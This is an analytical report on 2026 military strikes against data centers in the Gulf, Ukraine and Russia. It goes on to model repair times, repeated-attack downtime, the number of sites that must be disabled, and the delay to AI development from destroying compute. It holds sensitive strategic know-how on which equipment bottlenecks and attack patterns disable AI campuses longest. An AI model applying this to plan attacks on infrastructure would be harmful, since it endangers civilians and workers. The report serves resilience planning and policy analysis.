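American and Israeli strikes also hit at least two data centers in Tehran, according to the nonprofit Holistic Resilience, cited by Pulse. Goldman's tally from early August lists at least five data centers struck by Iran and the United States, only one of them Iranian. 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNN's coverage, identifies that one as a Tehran bank's data center. None of these accounts gives the size of the Iranian sites or how long they took to recover.

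Iran defended its strikes by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does share in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. However, cloud companies must store American government and military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they get special permission, according to researchers at the legal journal Just Security, who knew of no such permission for commercial sites in the Gulf. An analysis published by Georgia Tech, which cites these researchers, suggests that Iran may have wanted to unsettle the world economy instead. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE data centers on purpose.

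If Iran meant to scare investors, it partly succeeded. Goldman quotes Joe Macejak, an insurance broker at Marsh, as saying that some clients are reconsidering projects and some insurers are uncomfortable with certain risks. The Times of Israel reports that the UAE is also redesigning a large AI campus.

### Kyiv, September 2026

Russia began regular attacks on commercial data centers in Kyiv in September. Its Defense Ministry said the sites provided the Ukrainian army with communications and computing. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia wanted to make it harder for Ukrainians to use the internet and digital services. RTVI's chronology includes both the ministry's claims and statements from the companies. The companies' statements are better evidence of damage because they describe what stopped working.

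The first target was a BeMobile data center with room for up to 400 racks. Cloud providers renting space there confirmed temporary failures but moved most of their services to backup sites. By September 20, after reports that the damage had been dealt with, the ministry had announced a second strike on the same data center.

The attacks of September 23 had a wider effect, causing internet problems for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) lists at least four providers with partial failures. One of them, Utels, kept its core network equipment in a data center that was damaged and lost power. Utels reconnected most customers within about two hours. Another provider, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network.

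Two days later, Russian forces hit a Cosmonova data center twice. Staff were safe after the first strike that morning and tried to keep services going, but the second stopped the data center completely. The attack destroyed the room that housed it, and the company announced that the site would not reopen. One television channel suspended its work and two others had similar problems. The wider attack on Kyiv that day killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

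The hosting company MiroHost also lost its Kyiv data center, but only about one customer in 20 was affected because the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to cover for the site. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, says in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he arrived to find black smoke and a police cordon. The staff were in a shelter elsewhere during the strike. Stokel-Walker dates the destruction to September 23, while RTVI reports Olshansky's statement among the events of September 24.

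MiroHost's building was a total loss, but the company seems to have done better than the Amazon customers who kept everything in one place, because it had arranged its spare capacity before the attack. Amazon's customers in Bahrain had several weeks to move after the first damage, whereas MiroHost would have had no time.

According to RTVI, Ukraine has about 43 commercial data centers, some 27 of them in Kyiv. Russian forces had hit at least seven data centers in the city by September 25. If all seven are in RTVI's count, Russia hit about a quarter of Kyiv's commercial sites in less than a month. An employee of one damaged site said that Russia had attacked all of the country's largest data centers. Still, the 100,000 households with internet problems were a small part of a metropolitan area of more than three million people, so most of the city's connections must have run through equipment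 that survived. Operators have since moved data to other sites and kept the addresses secret.

### Russia, October 2026

Ukraine retaliated in October, when drones hit three data centers in four days. All three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud service. An unnamed senior official familiar with the operation said Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that they could do the same, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), an Armenian-language report.

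- Sasovo, October 8. Yandex opened this site in 2014 with room for tens of thousands of servers. The strike started a fire, and the company suspended operations. An entire zone of its cloud became unavailable, and customers in the other zones could not freely create new virtual machines or databases.
- Kaluga, October 9. Yandex designed the site for more than 3,800 racks and 63 megawatts. The Insider found that the grid operator had connected it in 2024 with a maximum demand of 49 megawatts. The strike disabled several modules, as the company calls separate parts of the site, and the company was still assessing the damage that day.
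- Vladimir, October 11. This data center stopped responding after the strike.

Thousands of businesses and households had delays or failures in online shopping, payments, taxis and food delivery. The websites of Russian Railways, several news outlets and the classified-ads company Avito also had problems on the day of the Sasovo strike.

Outside measurements support the company's account of a serious failure. João's *The Internet Brief #1*, a newsletter from the data company IPinfo, reports that Sasovo and Vladimir went offline. Only about 30% of the usual number of Yandex Cloud addresses responded to IPinfo's tests. Yandex kept announcing routes to the addresses that didn't respond, which suggests that the fault was inside the buildings. The newsletter also reports that the chart behind a popular claim that the strikes had halved Russian bot traffic mostly showed Yandex's own search crawler,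 a program that collects web pages.

Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told reporters a few days after the strikes that nobody knew how much damage they had done. He assumed the damage was considerable because two of the data centers were still off, probably Sasovo and Vladimir, the two that IPinfo saw go offline.

Yandex later said it had recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data. It could not restore the other 2.84% because the equipment was damaged and there were no backup copies, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools before the attacks lost nothing. These are the company's own figures, and it has not disclosed how many customers lost data or at which sites. The figures also do not show whether the damaged halls are working again, because Yandex could have restored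 the data to machines in another building.

### Yandex's supercomputers

The Yandex strikes are the clearest case so far of an attack on sites that train AI models. Yandex uses its three supercomputers to develop models such as YandexGPT. The Insider places two of them at Sasovo, and TechRadar places the third at Vladimir. Martin also writes that all three were in the data centers that Ukraine struck.

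All three machines were therefore probably in buildings that were struck, but they may not all have been damaged. Martin took the locations from an old Yandex announcement, and the company could have moved equipment since then. The Insider could not find out what happened to the two machines at Sasovo.

According to TechRadar, the three have peak speeds of 29.42, 20.03 and 20.64 petaflops, about 70 in total. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Martin identifies their accelerators as Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model. Nvidia rates each chip at a peak of 19.5 trillion calculations per second, so 70 petaflops corresponds to about 3,600 accelerators.

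That is a small number by the standards of leading AI companies, and Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. He cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China. The loss could matter much more within Russia, which cannot easily replace American chips. Shakirov says new equipment would be hard to get because worldwide demand is high and sanctions restrict what Russia can import.

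### Later strikes and the shortage of spare capacity

On October 14, Ukrainian drones attacked a Sberbank data center in the Saratov region. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and also develops AI models. One of its senior executives said the attack had not affected operations, which is plausible because Martin describes the site as still under construction. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls the Saratov data center Russia's biggest, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* calls Kaluga the largest. One may be using planned capacity and the other existing capacity.

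The social media company VK reported a drone strike on one of its data centers near St. Petersburg on October 18. IPinfo found that the share of addresses responding on the data center's network fell to about two thirds of normal, while VK's other network was unaffected. TechRadar's first report lists about five Russian data centers struck that month, all owned by Yandex, Sberbank or VK. Its second report, *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*, adds one connected with the Federal Tax Service.

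According to the same report, Russia had little room to move the lost work. Industry sources estimate that nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity is in use. Under the rule u ≤ 1 − s, a country at that level can lose only about 10% of its capacity before it has to turn customers away, even if work can run on any of the remaining capacity. Moscow has about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity, roughly equal to the capacity of the grid connection at Kaluga alone. Some Russian companies have started moving work abroad, and many are looking at Kazakhstan and Belarus. President Putin has ordered private data centers to set aside 10% of their capacity for Russian information services. Owners may keep using it until a government body calls for it, and must then hand it over within 24 hours.

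Russia has continued its own attacks. In early October its Defense Ministry claimed a strike on a bank's data center in Kyiv, and on December 2 it claimed a strike on a data center in Dnipro. The ministry said the Dnipro site processed reconnaissance data and satellite images for the Ukrainian army, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The extent of the damage was unknown when the article appeared.

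These accounts cover strikes on at least 22 separate data centers in 2026: 11 in Ukraine, 6 in Russia and 5 in the Gulf and Iran. The Russian ministry is the only source for four of the Ukrainian cases. The total leaves out repeat strikes, attacks on telephone company offices, and a Kyiv data center damaged by shelling in July. The true number is probably higher, because governments and companies at war have reasons to keep quiet about damage.

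### How long the effects lasted

The outcomes range from a two-hour interruption to a permanent loss. The table shows the better-documented cases and the latest known state of each.

| Site | What failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv data center used by Utels | building and power | most of Utels' customers online again in about two hours |
| MiroHost, Kyiv | the whole site | a loss, but about 19 in 20 customers unaffected |
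| Cosmonova, Kyiv | the whole room, after a second strike | a loss; the site will not reopen |
| Yandex, Sasovo | fire, then a full shutdown | an outage of about a week or more |
| Yandex, Kaluga | several modules | repair time unknown |
| Amazon, UAE | structure, power and water damage | data in one zone lost; two other zones still not fully restored after six months |
| Amazon, Bahrain | infrastructure in more than one zone | region offline since April; unmigrated data lost |

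Utels and MiroHost restored their services quickly, without waiting for a data center to be rebuilt. The recovery time of a service is therefore a poor guide to the state of the building. A company can announce that it is back to normal while a server hall is still in ruins, and the lost computing capacity may only show up later as a shortage.

Both Cosmonova and Amazon's Bahrain region stopped entirely after further damage. Staff can often repair or work around the first damage if they can enter the building and some of the equipment still works. A second attack can destroy the surviving equipment and any repairs, and make owners reluctant to send people and expensive new equipment back. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore has to be able to return, which is easier for an army within range than for saboteurs. But a military campaign can end quickly, and owners can then rebuild.

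### How the struck sites differ from a gigawatt AI campus

The reference campus would be far bigger than any site known to have been hit. Its peak demand of 1,200 to 1,400 megawatts would be 24 to 29 times the 49 megawatts that the grid operator allowed at Kaluga. It would have about 575,000 AI accelerators, about 160 times as many as the roughly 3,600 old ones in Yandex's three supercomputers.

An AI campus also has more valuable equipment in each room. Kaluga's 63 megawatts work out to less than 17 kilowatts for each of its 3,800 racks, while a modern AI rack draws more than 100. The reference campus has $26 billion of servers and network equipment in about 8,000 racks, or a little over $3 million per rack. A hall with 400 such racks, the capacity of the BeMobile site, would contain about $1.3 billion of equipment. Fire or water damage to the same area would therefore destroy much more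 computing power than it did in Kyiv or the Gulf.

Size gives some protection as well. The Kaluga strike disabled several modules and apparently left the rest of the site working. A campus with many buildings could lose one and keep the others running, unless the damage reached shared power or cooling equipment. If a campus had ten equal buildings and one was out of action for a year, the loss would equal 36.5 days of the whole campus's capacity.

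The most visible harm from the 2026 strikes was lost data and interrupted services. An AI developer with copies of its model weights at other sites could avoid much of both, though lost computing capacity would be harder to replace. MiroHost could reserve enough servers abroad to stand in for its Kyiv site, but no developer is likely to have another 575,000 accelerators idle.

Most of the largest AI campuses are harder to reach because they are in the United States. All the data centers struck in 2026 were in countries at war or in neighboring states within range of Iranian weapons. A planned exception is Stargate UAE, which its developers first conceived as a ten-square-mile site and which the Emirates are now redesigning. Iran has explicitly threatened it. Martin also reports that Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers in the region would be targets if the fighting resumed.

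An AI campus might also be easier to justify as a military target. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák explains in mitk.am's report that, under the Geneva Conventions, a data center is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. He thinks there may be grounds to treat a site as one if it stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, thinks the recent strikes probably violated international humanitarian law, and worries about the precedent because people everywhere increasingly depend on digital services. An attack on a campus that served both an army and millions of civilians would raise the same dispute on a larger scale.

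## Repair and replacement times

An air strike is over in minutes, but a data center stays down until somebody has repaired or replaced what broke. Crews can work on many things at once, so the slowest item roughly sets the length of the whole repair:

repair time ≈ max(time to replace each thing the site cannot run without).

The amount of damage often matters less than whether a replacement is available. Suppose a campus loses a transformer that carries a quarter of its power. If the owner has a spare that crews can install in three weeks, the loss equals about 5 days of the whole campus's power. If the owner has to order a new one and wait 128 weeks, the average in a 2025 survey, the loss equals 224 days.

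### What takes longest to replace

*Making the connection* (2025), a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, reports that in the second quarter of 2025 the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power and isolate faults. In 2021 the average wait for a transformer was around 50 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Demand has since outgrown factory capacity, and POWER Magazine reports that power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019.

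Reports from 2026 suggest that waits for transformers have not shortened. In May, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* said that an order can take more than three years. Both figures describe the slow end of the range, so the average wait may not have grown.

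Gas turbines take even longer to replace, which matters for a campus with its own power plant. *5 year waits and rising costs* (Noble, 2026) reports that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery and smaller ones 18 to 36 months. Noble manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body. Manufacturers give similar dates. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026), and a Mitsubishi Power executive spoke of five-year delivery times (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). The queue is still growing. In one quarter, GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of turbines and signed orders and reservations for 20 gigawatts (Jaffe, 2026). In October, the company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract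 by the end of the year (dpa-AFX, *KI-Stromhunger*).

Diesel generators and chillers are smaller, and manufacturers build them in series. A replacement probably takes several months to two years while factories are busy, but this is a rough estimate, not a survey result.

The wait for accelerators depends on the owner's place in the queue. If chip makers add as much compute in a year as the world now has, replacing the reference campus's 3% share would take 11 days of their total output. An owner who could buy only a tenth of that output would wait nearly four months. Each newer chip does more work, so the owner would need fewer of them to restore the lost capacity.

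*The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), an article in the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub, estimates that a data center building takes roughly two years to construct. The best-known fast build is the first Colossus site in Memphis, which xAI, now SpaceXAI, said it completed in 122 days in 2024. It held 100,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the number on the reference campus. The company avoided two of the longest waits by starting with an empty factory and using gas turbines on trailers while it waited for more grid power.

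| What is lost | Time to replace it | What can shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code, with a copy elsewhere | about an hour | a faster network line |
| Accelerators for a whole campus | four months or more (estimate) | priority with the chip maker |
| Switchgear | 10 months | compatible spares |
| Diesel generators and chillers | several months to two years (estimate) | rented units |
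| Data center building | about two years | an empty building that already has power |
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | turbines on trailers |
| Power transformer | two and a half years, sometimes over three | a compatible spare |
| Step-up transformer | nearly three years, sometimes four | a compatible spare |
| Large gas turbine | more than five years | repair of the damaged machine, or several small ones |
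| The only copy of some data | never | nothing |

These are wait times for new orders, and the owner of a single damaged campus may be able to avoid them. Developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before signing the Microsoft contract they will serve, according to Global Data Center Hub. A company with another campus under construction could send that site's transformers to the damaged one, if they fit. The damaged campus would then wait weeks or months for transport and installation, and the unfinished one would open late. An owner whose campuses were all damaged at once would have much less equipment to divert.

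### Repeated attacks

If an attacker keeps coming back, the site alternates between running and repair. Let U be the mean running time between successful attacks and R the repair time. Then

share of time running = U / (U + R).

If each repair takes 90 days and the site then runs for 30 days before the next attack, each cycle lasts 120 days and the site runs a quarter of the time. About three successful attacks a year are therefore enough to shut the site down for about 274 days a year.

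If the owner cuts the repair time to 10 days and the data center still runs for 30 days between attacks, the share of time it runs rises to three quarters. To bring that share back down to one quarter, the attacker would have to succeed about 27 times a year instead of three.

The formula treats every successful attack as stopping the whole site, and it leaves out attacks during repairs, which would make R longer. It also assumes that the owner keeps repairing. A company can decide to stop repairing, as Cosmonova did after the second strike on its data center in Kyiv.

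### Ukraine's electricity system

Ukraine's power system has gone through years of attack and repair, which no data center has. Russia began its mass strikes on October 10, 2022, with 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones that damaged 11 major energy facilities, according to *Four Years of Energy Warfare*, an overview by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience*, a review of the war's lessons, cites a ministry count of 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, with 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. *Ukraine* (2026), an appeal for repair aid, gives similar weapon totals for large combined attacks on all kinds of targets, so many of the missiles and drones in the ministry's count were probably aimed at targets other than energy infrastructure.

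Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of dispatchable capacity, from power plants that operators can turn up on demand. It lost 19 gigawatts in the first year, partly because Russia occupied some of the plants, and by mid-2024 about 12 gigawatts remained. Repairs brought the total back to an estimated 17.6 gigawatts before the winter of 2025–26, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ukraińska energetyka po najtrudniejszej zimie od wybuchu wojny*, a Polish opinion article. In mid-January 2026, capacity was down to roughly 11 gigawatts, while demand was 18.

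An interview with Ukraine's acting energy minister, Artem Nekrasov, gives rough values for U and R. Interfax-Ukraine's *As of Dec, energy companies restore half of 8 GW of generation* reports that Russia launched a mass strike every 10 to 15 days that autumn and damaged 8 gigawatts of generation in three months. Crews had restored about half by December, and Nekrasov thought full restoration would take two months if the strikes stopped.

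Putting 10 to 15 days and two months straight into the formula gives a share of 14–20%, which is far too low. The mistake is to treat the country as one site. Each mass strike hit only some of the plants, and the others kept running. For a system with many plants, the same formula applied to each plant gives

capacity out of service = capacity damaged per month × repair time in months.

Russia damaged about 2.7 gigawatts of capacity a month. If repairs take two months, about 5.3 gigawatts are out of service at any time, which leaves 12.3 of 17.6 gigawatts, or 70%. The reported 11 gigawatts is 62%, which would fit a repair time of about two and a half months. The match is only approximate because the capacity figures come from different officials, who may not count the same plants. On these figures, the average plant ran for at least four months between successful strikes, although Ukraine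 never went more than about two weeks without a mass strike.

Nekrasov's two-month estimate also proved hard to test because the strikes continued. Delo.ua's *Россия повредила более 9 ГВт генерации* reports that by March 2026 Russia had damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity since October, and crews had partly restored about 3.5. The restored total was no higher than the minister had reported in December because Russia had hit restored plants again.

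Large single targets fared worse than Ukraine's power grid as a whole. In the winter of 2025–26 Russia stopped spreading its strikes across the country and concentrated them on one city at a time, according to Rzeczpospolita. Ukrainian households had 1,951 hours without power in 2025, about 22% of the year, but in January 2026 parts of Kyiv were losing power for 17 hours or more a day. The city's three combined heat and power plants have a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Crews had been repairing them since the winter, but in October the head of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group told AFP she assumed that most were completely destroyed again, as reported in Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*. A gigawatt data center campus is comparable in power capacity to those plants combined and can't be moved either, so a determined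 campaign would probably affect it more like those plants than like the national grid.

Russia also cut nuclear plants off from their customers by destroying transmission equipment, so undamaged reactors could not deliver their power. An AI campus without a working transformer would likewise be unable to run its undamaged accelerators.

### Spare parts and foreign equipment

Ukraine was able to restore several gigawatts within months because its crews mostly repaired damaged plants instead of replacing them. A new large turbine takes five years to arrive. The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, put the cost of restoring the capacity damaged last winter at about $1 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita. Even if that covers only the 5.5 gigawatts still out of service in March, it is less than $200 per kilowatt, compared with about $3,000 for a new gas turbine by Noble's figures. Rebuilding and modernizing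 Ukraine's whole energy sector would cost nearly $91 billion over ten years.

In two years, Ukraine restored only about 5 of more than 25 gigawatts of lost generating capacity, according to EUISS, the European Union's security research institute. The lost capacity probably includes the roughly 6-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Ukrainian crews cannot restore because Russia occupies it.

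Where repair was possible, how fast it went depended heavily on compatible parts. DiXi Group found that standard repair kits, mobile substations and parts stored in advance cut restoration from weeks to days, and that they mattered more than the amount of money available. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltage levels. Much of the other donated equipment needed extra engineering work to fit.

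Ukraine now has a national reserve of transformers and a network of equipment depots. According to Delo.ua, the depots received 1,713 tonnes of foreign equipment and sent out 3,335 tonnes, so they must also have drawn on older stocks or other suppliers. But the IEA warns that Russian attacks are using up the world's remaining Soviet-era equipment. By Nekrasov's count, Russia knocked out an average of 60 transformers a month in late 2025.

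Ukrainian specialists estimate that critical infrastructure sites also lack 25–30% of the staff they need, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. Air-raid alerts can stop repair work for hours, and Russia sometimes strikes the same site twice in quick succession, which endangers repair crews.

Austria's grid operator reduced its transformers to four standard designs, so that one spare can serve many substations. A company that standardized the transformers across its AI campuses could keep a few shared spares and would have a better chance of finishing repairs in weeks.

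### A short attack and a sustained one

A single attack shuts down a campus until repairs are finished. If they take 90 days, the campus loses about 5% of its output over five years. The shutdown lasts close to a year or longer only if the attack destroys something that has a long waiting time and no substitute.

Under a sustained attack, the site keeps losing the share R / (U + R), and then needs one more repair time to recover after the attack ends. The attacker has to keep spending resources to maintain this loss. After thousands of strikes over more than three years, Ukraine's grid still supplied most of the country's demand, and it recovered when conditions allowed. In September 2026, a month of mild weather, Ukraine exported 6.2 times as much electricity as it imported, according to UNN. By October 9, new strikes had caused blackouts in Kyiv and seven regions.

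Ukraine's government had to keep repairing its power grid because millions of people needed heat and light. An AI company has more freedom to move its work or build somewhere else, and its investors and insurers might insist that it do so. A few successful attacks could therefore close a commercial campus that a state would have kept repairing.

### What needs no repair

A model survives the loss of a campus as long as a copy of its weights exists elsewhere. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer the 2-trillion-weight model's 4 terabytes of weights in 53 minutes, and the code is far smaller. The developer can then run the model on any suitable accelerators it still has or can rent.

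A model still in training needs repeated backups. If a checkpoint is three times the size of the weights, sending it over the same line takes about 2.7 hours. A developer who starts sending the newest checkpoint as soon as the last transfer ends would lose at most about 5.3 hours of training if the campus failed. If the only checkpoints were on the campus, a failure sixty days into the run would force the developer to find another site and repeat sixty days of computing.

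Other files can be just as irreplaceable, including training data that a company collected itself, records of past experiments and, as in the Gulf, data that customers stored only on the site. Storing copies abroad can protect these files, but Mint notes that Russia's strict rules on keeping data inside the country limit this option for Russian companies, so their backups may have to stay within range of the same drones.

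## How many sites must be disabled, and how much delay it buys

The owner of a wrecked campus can move its work to other sites and buy new accelerators, so a two-year repair does not necessarily delay its AI development by two years. The delay depends on how much compute the disabled sites held, how well the surviving chips can take over their work, and how fast the industry adds new compute.

### How concentrated AI compute is

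In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, or about 0.5% each on average. Removing half of the world's AI compute would mean disabling all 86 and about a dozen more of average size. It would take more sites if the untracked ones are smaller, which seems likely. But if the 86 sites hold 79% of the world's AI compute, the top of Epoch AI's range, a few dozen of the largest would hold half of the world's total.

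An earlier count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American data centers, which together had the computing power of about 2.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit. That was about 15% of all the AI compute that chip makers had delivered.

AI compute is much more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data leave out some owners, so the true share could differ. The boards of these five companies could order the shutdown of more compute than an attacker would remove by destroying a hundred average sites.

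All five companies are American, although some of their sites are abroad, such as Amazon's in the Gulf. China's share is about 14%, according to supply and demand estimates.

The company that owns a chip often isn't the one using it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google divides its compute among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, while Meta rents chips in addition to those it owns. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. An attacker who wanted to delay one lab's next model would therefore have fewer sites to disable than the world total suggests, but the lab could then try to rent some of the compute that others use.

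### Training across distant sites

Developers have usually trained a model at one site because the accelerators exchange data constantly. Training across distant sites extends the method that Meta used to contain failures, with a whole site as one group of accelerators. The constant exchanges then stay inside each site. Between sites, only the changes to the weights have to travel, and the line speed this requires is

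line speed = size of the update / time allowed for sending it.

For a model with 2 trillion weights, an update is 4 terabytes. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites send updates in the background, each site needs a connection that carries 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. If the accelerators have to wait for the update and the developer accepts a two-second pause, the connection must carry 16 terabits per second. One modern pair of long-distance optical fibers can carry about that much, so a large company can afford it.

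The sites can also exchange updates less often. If each site trains alone for 100 steps before they average their weights, they send 4 terabytes every 2,000 seconds, which needs a line of only 16 gigabits per second. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run learns less from the same amount of computing. It is uncertain how large this loss would be for the biggest models.

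Companies have used both approaches. In 2023, Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model on accelerators in several data centers. Microsoft has used its own fiber network to connect the training site it built without generators to another large site in a different state, so that both can work on the same model. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights, a two-hundredth of the size in the example above, on computers on three continents connected by the ordinary internet.

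If a training run uses five equal sites and can continue without any one of them, losing a site cuts its speed to 80%, so a job with 60 days left takes 75. If the same job ran at a single site, losing that site would stop it until the developer found room elsewhere. Splitting the run also makes it depend on the data lines between sites, but if a fast line fails, the sites can exchange data less often over a slower one.

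Distributed training would not protect a country that had not prepared. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate over whether states could stop each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. It lists distributed training as one way the United States might continue after an attack, but also gives the counterargument that compute is currently very centralized, and that spending time, effort and money on defending it could let a rival catch up.

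### Moving work to the surviving chips

A developer that loses part of its compute has to choose between serving customers and doing research. Suppose it spends 37% of its compute on serving customers and 63% on research and training, then loses half of the total. If it keeps serving every customer, it has 13% of its original compute left for research, a cut of about four-fifths. If it stops serving customers entirely, research gets 50%, a cut of about a fifth.

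A company that depends on its customers' payments would probably protect much of the computing capacity that serves them. A government that had taken over the project could shift that capacity to developing the next model, so the same attack might delay the model far less. Customers, many of whom run businesses and public services, would notice the reduced service at once.

Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, so losing a few sites would rarely take either offline, according to a Vox article on how people might stop a rogue AI.

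### A model of strikes on compute

The 2026 strikes are known to have hit only a few thousand AI accelerators, so it is hard to judge from them how much delay a large attack would cause. One simulation uses four steps to estimate the delay from attacks on the United States and China.

1. It sets a target, the amount of computation needed to train a model at a given level, such as an AI as good as the best human researchers or a superintelligence. The target is in effective compute, which multiplies the raw computation by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method halves the computation that a task needs, every existing chip is worth twice as much.
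2. It projects each country's compute, using a published forecast of global growth and public data on how that compute divides between countries and clusters. China's share falls from 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.
3. It estimates how fast algorithms improve as compute grows, using a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
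4. It removes the destroyed compute, recalculates the timeline and counts the delay in reaching the target.

The simulation varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip production, whether the strikes continue, and whether the defender gathers its surviving chips into one project.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centers only | 50–90% of the compute installed at the time | little delay, because new compute soon makes up the loss |
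| Chip supply only | factories that make and package advanced chips | a peak delay nearly ten times longer, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both together | installed compute and chip factories | a similar peak, which falls off less for later attacks |
| Repeated strikes | both, then 90% of the new compute each month | the longest delay |

Strikes on the chip supply become less effective as AI development advances. Early on, most of the compute a project will need does not exist yet, so stopping chip production keeps most of it from being built. By the time there is clear evidence of very powerful AI, the defender has already installed most of what it needs. Governments are least likely to order such an attack early, when it would achieve the most, because they do not yet have that evidence.

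The simulation suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. No simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The attacker would have to destroy several dozen data centers and factories in total, and a single one can consist of many buildings.

The estimate of "several dozen" sites looks low compared with Epoch AI's current data, in which 86 sites hold less than half of the world's compute. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the simulation counts one country's sites and assumes that companies will keep building larger clusters. If companies spread their chips over more sites instead, there will be more sites to disable.

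China would have to destroy far more sites than the United States would, and at a greater distance. China also depends on imported and smuggled American-designed chips, so attacking the chip supply would slow its own projects.

### Why the effect of one strike fades

A simple calculation shows why a single attack on data centers does so little in the simulation. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year, an attacker destroys a share s of it, and the construction of new sites continues as planned. If L is the amount of compute a project needs, as a multiple of what existed on the day of the attack, then

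delay in years = log₂(1 + s / L).

| Compute the project needs | Delay if half is destroyed | Delay if 90% is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| the same as on the day of the attack | 7 months | 11 months |
| twice as much | 4 months | 6 months |
| four times as much | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| eight times as much | 1 month | 2 months |

An attack destroys a fixed number of chips, while the number being built keeps growing. A project that needs eight times today's compute would have to wait three years anyway, and losing 90% of today's chips would add less than two months.

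Repeated strikes change this, because they also remove the new compute. If the attacker destroys 90% of the stock and then 90% of everything added later, the defender always has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have. It stays 3.3 doublings behind, which is 3.3 years in this example. If the attacker has also cut chip production by 90%, only one in a hundred of the planned new chips reaches a working data center, and the defender needs about six and a half years to regain the compute it had just before the first strike.

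If better algorithms double the value of each chip every year while the strikes continue, the defender regains its effective compute in about 2.7 years instead of six and a half. These figures are much cruder than the simulation, but they show that the simulation's modest delays depend heavily on software continuing to improve during the strikes.

The chips left after an attack also matter more than their number suggests, because research speed rises less than proportionally with compute. If it rose with the square root of compute, a project with half its chips would work at 71% of its former speed, and one with a tenth would work at 32%. An attacker would have to disable 99% of the chips to slow research to 10% of its former speed.

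### Gathering the surviving chips into one project

After a major attack, the defender's government could take over the surviving compute and give it to the leading lab. The simulation assumes that the lab receives 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built later, and uses all of it for AI research. Under these assumptions, the takeover nearly cancels the delay from a combined strike on data centers and chip factories. After a strike on the chip supply alone, the leading lab can end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

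The reason is that the leading lab had only part of the country's compute to begin with. Let a be its share before the attack, with 37% of that going to customers. Research then had 0.63 × a of the national total. After the takeover it has 0.9 times the surviving share. Research breaks even when

surviving share = 0.63 × a / 0.9 = 0.7 × a.

If the lab had 20% of national compute, the attacker would have to destroy 86% of the country's compute to leave the lab with less for research than it had before the attack. If the attacker destroyed only half, the lab would have about 3.6 times as much for research as before.

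This would probably be harder in practice. The seized accelerators would be of different types and spread across many sites, often without the fast network connections that distributed training needs. Companies and public services that relied on them would lose their AI systems, possibly during a war. Moving the lab's software onto the seized accelerators would also take time, though more likely weeks than years.

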